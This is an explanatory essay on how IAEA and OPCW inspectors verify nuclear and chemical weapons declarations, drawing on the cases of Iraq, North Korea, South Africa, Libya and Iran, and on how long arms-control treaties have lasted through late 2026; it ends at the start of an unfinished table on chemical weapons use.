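Lists of states that had nuclear or chemical weapons programmes depend partly on what inspectors found. IAEA and OPCW inspectors start from what a government declares it has. They have been good at checking whether these declarations are accurate and much worse at finding what they leave out.

### How nuclear safeguards work

A non-nuclear member of the NPT first declares all its nuclear material and describes the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors check that the building matches the drawings and then keep an account of the material. The opening stock, plus everything that came in, minus everything that went out, should equal what is there at the end of the period, usually a year. Inspectors call any difference "material unaccounted for".

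At a reactor, where fuel arrives in assemblies that inspectors can count, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material should be zero. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, it never is, because material sticks to the pipes and every instrument has some error. Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurement error is 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a loss, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the missing amount must be at least about 3.3 times the error, or more than 260 kilograms, which is enough for dozens of bombs. At the largest plants, inspectors therefore take stock more often and rely heavily on other methods.

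Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. They put a seal on a container or a reactor lid and later check it for tampering, while cameras record any movement of fuel. Inspectors also weigh items, measure their radiation and send samples to laboratories. They cannot test everything, so they choose items at random. If a store holds 200 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, a government that wants 8 kilograms must replace four cans with dummies. Inspectors must open 32 cans for an even chance of picking at least one dummy, and 87 for a 90 per cent chance.

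How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The table gives the amounts and times from the IAEA's safeguards glossary, along with the agency's traditional goal for detecting missing material.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
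| The same, as oxide or another compound | The same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

A report from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, questions whether the system gives timely warning, because the agency's detection goal for metal is three or four times as long as conversion takes. The agency's own rule is that the two should be about equal. However, the conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested every other part of the bomb. Few states have done so, though Iraq tried to in 1990.

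### Iraq before and after 1991

Until the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the declared buildings took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraqi scientists worked secretly in the rest and at other sites Iraq never declared. They spent more than $1 billion trying at least five ways to enrich uranium, according to Albright (1997) in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*.

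Their most advanced method used giant magnets to bend a beam of uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 curves slightly more than the rest, so it lands in a separate collector. The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way, then abandoned the method as too expensive and declassified much of it. Export control lists did not include the main equipment.

After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. The first team, in May 1991, found stripped buildings at Tuwaitha. At a second site, Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the team noticed an electricity supply far too large for one. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs as soon as the team had left, and veterans of the Manhattan Project helped to work out what Tarmiya was for. In late June guards kept the next team out of a military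 camp for three days, and by then the discs were gone. The inspectors went to another camp without notice. Two of them climbed a water tower, saw a convoy leaving by the back gate, and sent colleagues to photograph nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment programmes. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

Inspectors had also missed violations in the buildings they did visit. Albright describes how Iraq made its own uranium fuel, irradiated it in an inspected reactor and separated 2.7 grams of plutonium from it. That is about one three-thousandth of a significant quantity, and periodic checks on declared material were unlikely to detect it.

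In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq ordered a crash programme to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel within six months, which was also the usual gap between inspections. The fuel contained 39.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, of which roughly 33 kilograms was uranium-235. Bombing stopped the work in January 1991, before Iraq had extracted any uranium. Some inspectors later thought Iraq could otherwise have finished a device by the end of that year.

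Although inspectors had the right to go anywhere, they learned of the crash programme only in August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and Iraq handed over half a million pages of documents. Albright stresses how much came out then. Baute (2004), who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, says in *Timeline Iraq* that inspectors had broadly uncovered the nuclear programme well before. Both can be right, since inspectors had found the factories by 1992 but not every plan for using them.

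### North Korea's plutonium

In its first declaration, on 4 May 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, obtaining about 100 grams from a few damaged fuel rods. By July, inconsistencies had appeared in the figures, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

Inspectors in North Korea wiped cloths over the insides of the sealed boxes where technicians handled fresh plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) explains how laboratories dated the plutonium in these samples. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago the separation took place. There are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241 after one year, about 10 after two years and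 about 16 after three. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated batches of plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium North Korea had shown the inspectors, so at least some of the waste came from other fuel.

The measurements showed that the declaration was false but not how much plutonium it left out. If the extra plutonium came from a small research reactor, it amounted to tens of grams. If it came from the main reactor at Yongbyon, it could have been several kilograms, and Albright, who also used intelligence reports, thought 6 to 13 kilograms possible. Examining the waste might have settled the question. American satellite photographs showed two likely waste stores near the plant, one of which North Korea had covered with earth and landscaped, with newly planted trees according to the United Nations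 account.

The IAEA asked to see both sites and North Korea refused, saying they were military. In February 1993 the agency demanded a "special inspection", which the safeguards agreement already allowed. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, less than eleven months after the first declaration, the agency's board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council.

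The best remaining evidence was the fuel in the main reactor, because rods from known positions would have shown whether North Korea had replaced the core. In May 1994 North Korea rapidly unloaded the fuel and would not let inspectors select rods, and within weeks that evidence was lost. Inspectors had quickly detected the lie, but they could not force North Korea to preserve what they needed to determine its extent.

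### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 without mentioning that it had built nuclear weapons and taken them apart. It had to declare the uranium it possessed, but not what it had used the uranium for. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency wanted inspectors to verify that the declaration was complete, as well as check what was on it.

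The inspectors went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant. Uranium waste is a useful check on such records because, at typical settings, each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium leaves more than 200 kilograms of depleted uranium behind. A government hiding one bomb's worth would also have to account for about six tonnes of waste. The figures did not balance at first, but after more work the inspectors concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

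Inspectors had been working in South Africa for about eighteen months when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament, on 24 March 1993, that the country had built nuclear bombs. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes how the announcement complicated the inspectors' work. Weapons experts joined the team, which examined the remaining records and components and watched the test shafts in the Kalahari being made unusable. South Africa had already destroyed many of the design documents.

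South Africa is the best example of inspectors confirming that a state has given up nuclear weapons, but they needed unusual help. The country let them enter abandoned buildings and question the people who had worked there. Inspectors interviewed for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from the American government laboratory PNNL, emphasized the importance of this openness. Their conclusion was still a judgement about old records from an unreliable plant, and a small amount of missing uranium could have fallen within the margin of error.

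### What the Additional Protocol changed

These cases persuaded governments that checking declared material was not enough. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state can add to its safeguards agreement. It requires states to report uranium mines, research plans, exports of specialised equipment and activities that do not involve nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. If they have questions about a place elsewhere, they can take samples there too.

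The extra information lets the agency draw what it calls a "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Without the protocol, it can conclude this only about the material the state has declared.

Baute argues that with such powers in the 1980s, inspectors would have stopped Iraq from hiding most of its work at Tuwaitha. The argument seems right for the other three-quarters of the site, but it is less convincing for Tarmiya, which was not a declared nuclear site. The protocol lets inspectors ask about an undeclared site, but they first need a reason to suspect it, and in 1991 much of the reason for suspicion came from foreign intelligence.

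Joining the Additional Protocol is voluntary, and many states have not done so. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 137 non-nuclear states with both agreements at the end of 2024 and 47 with only the basic safeguards agreement. The gap has narrowed slightly since then. *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), welcomes the protocols of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guinea and Somalia. Most of the states still without a protocol have almost no nuclear material. The exceptions matter more, and in 2025 they included Brazil and Iran, which had both enriched uranium, as well as Argentina, Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

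The agency does not automatically draw the broader conclusion for states with the protocol in force. According to the same statement, it has done so for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others.

### Inspecting the chemical industry

The OPCW cannot account for chemicals the way the IAEA accounts for plutonium, because industry makes some of the relevant chemicals in such large quantities that the amount needed for a weapon would fall within the margin of error. Members of the CWC instead declare their weapons, their former weapons plants and any factory that handles listed chemicals above certain amounts. The table gives the main annual thresholds for a single site.

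| Chemicals | Example | Declare above | Open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost any amount (a country may have one tonne in all, for research, medicine or protection) | All declared production facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, a mustard precursor | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some | 200 tonnes |

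A Schedule 2 plant gets 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to four days. Plants in the last two rows get five days' notice and a one-day visit. Inspectors tour the site, compare records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, sometimes using their own equipment to analyse samples. The American Chemical Society calls these visits cooperative events meant to verify the declaration. By June 2014, after 17 years, inspectors had visited just over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites.

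Inspectors watched the weapons themselves much more closely. They counted declared munitions, sealed the stores and stayed at the destruction plants while the plants were running. Workers fed in a known number of shells or tonnes of agent, and inspectors watched in person and by camera until nothing usable was left. The destroyed tonnage is therefore one of the most reliable figures in arms control.

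A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of having undeclared weapons can ask it for an explanation, either directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council. It can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in the other country, which the accused state has no right to refuse. The council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous or abusive. Inspectors can reach the country on as little as 12 hours' notice, and the host must let them inside the site within 108 hours of their arrival, though it may cover equipment and otherwise restrict what they see.

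No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without asking for one, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States should have tried one in 2018 before it bombed suspected Syrian sites. Governments have reasons to hold back. A request may expose how the accusing government got its information, the accused may demand an inspection in return, and a team that arrives after four days and finds nothing will appear to clear the suspect. The threat of a challenge may still deter some cheating, but probably less with each accusation that nobody follows up.

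### Libya's second declaration

Libya joined the CWC in 2004, after Muammar Gaddafi had promised to give up his weapons programmes, including a secret effort to enrich uranium that IAEA inspectors had not detected. Libya declared mustard agent in bulk containers and large quantities of precursors, and crushed more than 3,000 empty bombs while OPCW inspectors watched.

Workers began destroying the agent in October 2010. They had eliminated about 13.5 tonnes when a heating unit failed in February 2011, as the revolt against Gaddafi was beginning, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*. The OPCW (2011) sent inspectors back in November, after Gaddafi's death, to check whether anyone had taken agent from the desert depot at Ruwagha during the fighting, and they found that nobody had.

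That same month the new government declared weapons that Gaddafi had hidden, according to *2011 Libyan Disclosures* from IDSA, an Indian defence research institute. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012. They also examined artillery shells at the Libyans' request and determined that the shells were chemical munitions, the OPCW reported. The declared total of mustard rose to 26.3 tonnes.

Libya hid only a small share of its sulfur mustard, but that share was already loaded in munitions an army could have fired. OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Bulk Sulfur Mustard Stockpile* (2013) lists 1.6 tonnes in shells, bombs and bomb cartridges, about 6 per cent of the total. Inspectors had verified the rest of the stockpile for seven years without finding the loaded munitions, and nobody had asked for a challenge inspection. They learned of the munitions because a new government, which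 had no reason to keep its predecessor's secret, disclosed them.

### Who sees, how fast, and who acts

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Sees well | Declared nuclear material | Declared weapons and their destruction |
| Sees poorly | Undeclared plants, and weapons work that uses no nuclear material | Hidden stocks, and short production runs in ordinary factories |
| Speed | One month to a year for declared material; often years for secret sites | Immediate at destruction plants; years between visits to many factories |
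| Acts on a finding | Board of 35 states, then the Security Council | Council of 41 states and the annual conference, then the Security Council |

Secret nuclear work is easier to detect than secret chemical work because enrichment and reprocessing leave particles that a laboratory can identify years later. Inspectors caught North Korea by analyzing the chemistry of its plutonium. A chemical plant, by contrast, can make a batch of precursor, clean its pipes and return to legal work.

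Neither agency has much power to punish violations. In June 1994 the IAEA penalized North Korea by suspending about $250,000 a year in technical aid. American officials wanted United Nations sanctions but, Albright reports, struggled to overcome Chinese and Japanese opposition. Inspectors can give governments evidence, but the governments decide whether acting on it is worthwhile.

### Watching missiles from space

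American and Soviet arms treaties began without inspectors. Under the 1972 SALT I agreements, each side monitored the other with its own satellites, which the treaties called "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarine launch tubes, but not the warheads inside a missile. The agreements therefore capped launchers, and both sides went on fitting more warheads to each missile.

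Satellites caught large violations. In 1983 American analysts spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, at a site the ABM Treaty did not allow. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years before admitting it. The INF Treaty introduced inspectors, and later treaties used them to check what satellites could not. Under New START, an inspector could pick a missile, have the host remove its nose cone, and count the warheads, which stayed under covers.

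Photographs are much less useful for finding a secret programme than for counting known weapons. The IAEA used satellite images of Iraq while inspectors were shut out between 1998 and 2002. Baute found the images helpful for planning inspections but far from enough to show whether nuclear work was going on.

### What a clean record is worth

A clean inspection report is more reassuring when inspectors had a better chance of finding a violation. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a government has a secret programme. If inspectors would find such a programme half the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. If they would find it one time in ten, the chance falls only to 9 per cent. Iraq's clean record in the 1980s was weak evidence that it had no secret programme, because inspectors were looking at a quarter of one site.

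The IAEA's record in Iraq in early 2003 was much stronger. It had made 247 inspections at 147 sites and found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the search after the invasion confirmed this. But inspectors could not offer certainty. The IAEA had warned in the 1990s that "some uncertainty was inevitable" in any attempt to prove that a whole country was hiding nothing.

Outsiders also see little of the evidence. Safeguards rules reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) forbid the IAEA to publish most of what it learns unless its board and every state directly concerned agree. No one can count the programmes that governments never started because they expected to be caught. Baute thinks the intrusive inspections of the 1990s deterred Iraq from any sizeable prohibited work, which is plausible but hard to measure.

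The known failures are not a fair sample of all cheating either. Iraq's secrets came out after it lost a war and an official defected, and Libya's hidden shells came to light after a revolution. A government that cheated but has had no defeat, defection or revolution would still have a clean record.

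## Breaches, withdrawals and expired treaties: how long restraint has lasted

The end dates in the table below are firm because a government usually has to leave a treaty in public. The list of breaches is probably incomplete, since a government can hide cheating for decades. Durations run from the day an agreement took effect to the day it lapsed, or to December 2026 if it is still in force.

Besides the main treaties, the table includes three narrower agreements. The 2002 Moscow Treaty capped deployed American and Russian warheads but had no inspections of its own. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. In the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions.

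| Agreement | Whose weapons or plants it limited | Years | How it ended, or who breached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | United States, Soviet Union | 5 | Expired on schedule in 1977 |
| SALT II | United States, Soviet Union | 0 | Never took effect; the United States openly passed its limits in 1986 |
| ABM Treaty | United States, Soviet Union | 30 | The Soviet Union built a banned radar; the United States withdrew in 2002 |
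| INF Treaty | United States, Soviet Union | 31 | Russia built a banned missile, according to NATO; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I | United States, Russia and three other ex-Soviet states | 15 | Expired on schedule in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty | United States, Russia | 8 | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START | United States, Russia | 15 | Russia suspended its part in 2023; expired in 2026 |
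| Agreed Framework | North Korea | 8 | Collapsed in 2002 over secret enrichment |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran | 2 | The United States left in 2018; Iran passed the limits from 2019 |
| Geneva Protocol | All members | 98 so far | Italy and Iraq used gas against other members |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | All members | 63 so far | Debris from some underground tests crossed borders |
| NPT | Mainly non-nuclear states | 56 so far | North Korea left in 2003; the IAEA's board also found Iraq, Romania, Libya, Iran and Syria in breach of safeguards |
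| Biological Weapons Convention | All members | 51 so far | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme |
| CWC | All members | 29 so far | Libya hid weapons; Syria used them; many governments accuse Russia of using them |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | All signatories | 0 | Not in force, but no signatory has openly tested since it opened |

The six superpower treaties that took effect lasted about 17 years on average, while the five broad treaties in force have lasted an average of 60 years so far.

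Some of the gap comes from how governments wrote the agreements. Four of the six superpower treaties had an end date and either expired or gave way to a successor. Unlike a ban on gas, a cap on missiles needs updating as forces change. Only the ABM and INF treaties ended because a member withdrew. The United States left both, each after about 30 years.

A treaty between two countries also ends when either one leaves, whereas the NPT continued after North Korea withdrew. Counting withdrawals per year of membership accounts for that difference. The six superpower treaties had two withdrawals in roughly 200 combined years of membership, while the NPT has had one in nearly 9,000.

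None of the five nuclear-weapon states has left the NPT in about 240 combined years of membership. If they had left at the rate at which the United States and Russia have left treaties limiting their own forces, we would expect about two exits by now, with around a 10 per cent chance of none. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that whether a limit lasts depends on what it restricts as well as on how strong the country is, and that the strongest powers are quicker to leave treaties that restrain them than one that mainly restrains others.

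Limits on the weaker states in the table have not always lasted long either. Those on North Korea lasted eight years, and those on Iran lasted two.

### How the superpower treaties ended

President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty because he wanted defences against missiles from states such as North Korea. The day after the treaty ended, Russia dropped START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. No immediate arms race followed. The United States has since deployed 44 long-range interceptors, fewer than the 100 the treaty allowed at one site, though the treaty banned a defence of the whole country.

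In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone as answers to American defences, though Russia might have built some of these weapons anyway. Golden Dome, the larger defence project that President Trump announced in 2025, threatens to fuel a new arms race, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026).

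The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and made counter-accusations about American missile-defence launchers in Romania. President Trump also complained about China, which had never joined the treaty and had built hundreds of missiles in the banned ranges. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days later. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

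New START's verification broke down before its limits expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to keep to the limits. For the treaty's last three years, each side therefore relied on satellites and the other's word to judge compliance.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year. Trump turned the offer down and did not try to negotiate a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Any such talks seem to have produced nothing. In September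 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

The growth of China's nuclear arsenal made a cap covering only the United States and Russia harder to renew. Peach (2026), in *Winter 2026 Bulletin*, puts the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads and expects 1,000 by 2030. This buildup breaks no treaty, but the United States now wants China included in any new limit. China refuses, and it has less reason to accept a limit while the American and Russian stockpiles each hold more than 5,000 warheads, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out.

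The smaller arsenals are growing too. Britain raised its ceiling to 260 warheads in 2021. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would add to its arsenal of roughly 290 warheads, which had shrunk or stayed level for three decades. Neither country had ever accepted a treaty limit on its number of warheads, so each could reverse course by announcing a new policy.

### A test ban without the force of law

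The halt in nuclear testing has held up better. Apart from North Korea, no country has openly exploded a nuclear device since India and Pakistan did in 1998, and none of the five nuclear-weapon states has done so since 1996. The strongest powers have therefore limited their own weapons programmes for 30 years under a treaty that never took effect, about as long as the ABM and INF treaties were in force. The halt may have lasted because those powers gave up little, as they had all finished their test programmes first.

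Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in November 2023. Putin said he wanted to mirror the position of the United States, which has signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and said it would not test unless the United States did.

In October 2025 Trump ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) explain in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the order confused people because the Department of Energy is responsible for warheads and tests them in many ways without a nuclear explosion, while the military tests missiles. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify which kind of test Trump meant.

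Early in 2026, American officials accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur, its old test site, in June 2020. They also accused Russia of very low-yield testing. No one has independently confirmed either charge, and the seismic data on the Chinese event are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Inspectors could visit the site at short notice if the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) were in force. The treaty is not in force because nine states whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

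American engineers are trying to get better at detecting nuclear tests from a distance. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to learn how to recognise small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026).

### North Korea's exit

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it agreed to freeze its plants at Yongbyon in return for power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, while the reactors fell years behind schedule.

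In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret effort to enrich uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served 89 days of its notice period ten years earlier. Members have never formally agreed on whether the withdrawal was legal, and conference chairs have avoided the question by keeping North Korea's nameplate themselves.

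North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006 and has tested five more since. The last, in September 2017, was probably more than ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Analysts think North Korea now has about 50 warheads.

The freeze halted work on two larger North Korean reactors that together could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. They sat neglected for eight years, and North Korea never finished them. But the freeze did not cover undeclared plants, so it did not stop the enrichment programme.

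Enforcement lasted longer than the agreement but has since weakened. From 2006 to 2017 the Security Council imposed increasingly severe sanctions on North Korea, with Russia and China voting in favour. In March 2024 Russia vetoed renewing the mandate of the expert panel that monitored them. By then it was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, and North Korean troops later fought on the Russian side. Coe and Vaynman's model depends on two great powers both preferring to stop new nuclear states, and Russia no longer acts as though it prefers to stop North Korea.

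### Ukraine's surrendered weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 of its strategic warheads and a larger number of short-range ones were in Ukraine. The short-range weapons were in Russia by May 1992. The Ukrainian parliament was more reluctant to give up the rest and wanted compensation and protection in return.

On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it, and to consult if questions arose about those commitments. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. Ukraine joined the NPT the same day and sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. It received reactor fuel and American money for the dismantling.

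Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The United States, Britain and others responded with sanctions and later large supplies of weapons. They did not send troops, which they had never promised to do.

It is not clear that Ukraine could have used the warheads that many people think it should have kept. Moscow held the launch codes, and Ukraine had no plants to make fissile material or replace ageing warhead parts, though it had excellent missile engineers. It might have built a working deterrent with several years and a lot of money, but it had little of either, and Russia and the United States were both pressing it to disarm.

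Russia's invasion of Ukraine damages future disarmament bargains, because a government asked to give up a weapon in return for written assurances can now point to a case in which one of the guarantors invaded. Ukraine has still stayed in the NPT through more than four years of full-scale war.

### Iran under the deal and after it

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is unusually clear evidence that an agreement caused restraint. Before the deal took effect in January 2016, Iran shipped out about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. It then enriched uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, under close inspection. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months before the deal.

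Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles. Iran waited a year and then exceeded them step by step. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which takes nearly all the work needed to enrich natural uranium to weapons grade, about 90 per cent.

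EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA last estimated the stock of this material on 13 June 2025, at 440.9 kilograms. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly ten times the agency's significant quantity.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. That September Britain, France and Germany brought back the United Nations sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted.

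Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. Seventeen months after the bombing, the agency still did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By November it had become a "frozen war of rival blockades" around the Strait of Hormuz (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

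In the quarter before the IAEA board met that month, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Nobody outside Iran can say where the highly enriched uranium is.

Bombing set back Iran's enrichment capacity much more abruptly than the deal did, but it ended the inspections from which other governments learned how much material Iran had. Iran is also using the attacks as an argument against the NPT. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a withdrawal bill in September, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described the debate as intense. On 23 November the head of a parliamentary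 committee said several drafts were ready and awaiting a decision from the leadership, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Iran had threatened to leave many times before, and it may gain more from making the threat than from carrying it out.

### The 2026 review conference and the Shenzhen summit

The dispute over Iran also led to the failure of the NPT's review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May. These conferences adopt their conclusions by consensus. The final draft included a line that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the line, but Iran rejected it and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded sites had been removed (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).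 The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

It was the third review conference in a row to fail. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern weapons-free zone, and Russia had blocked it in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that three consecutive conferences had never failed before, though delegates came very close to agreement this time.

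A review conference's failure to agree on a final document is a weak sign that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is decaying. Only four of the treaty's eleven review conferences have adopted a full final document, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. Many states joined after the failures of 1980 and 1990, and North Korea left after the successful conference of 2000. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) describes 16 years of deadlock in a treaty that remains one of the most widely accepted on security.

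*Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) lists what was removed between the first draft and the final one, which delegates nearly adopted. The deletions included criticism of expanding arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five had worked together to remove such commitments, even as the United States accused China of secret testing and China accused the United States of exaggerating threats. However, other members defeated an American attempt to remove support for the test ban.

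Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, afterwards warned the five nuclear-weapon states not to assume that others would keep their promises if the five ignored their own. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, similarly complains of strong rhetorical support but weak follow-through. No member announced that it was leaving, and the next conference is due in 2031.

Talks among the three largest nuclear powers have gone no further. An American official said at the conference that the United States had sent Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and testing. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports that diplomatic sources could not confirm a written proposal. China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, said that China had "no interest" in the kind of multilateral talks the United States wanted.

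In May Trump raised a three-way cap on warheads with President Xi Jinping in Beijing and said the response was very positive, according to AP's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). By October his administration was pressing for a smaller step, in which the United States and China would visit each other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026).

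Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. Their declaration set no timetable and did not mention negotiations to reduce weapons, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with it. The Arms Control Association notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement on disarmament in 2022, and that the five have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 with no tangible results. As of early December 2026, no negotiations on limits were under way.

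### Chemical weapons in use again

Members of the CWC have destroyed every weapon they declared, yet chemical weapons have again been used in war and assassination. The table lists the main cases. Russia denies responsibility for the cases attributed to it, and Assad's government denied responsibility for all those in Syria.

| Case | Who attributed it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
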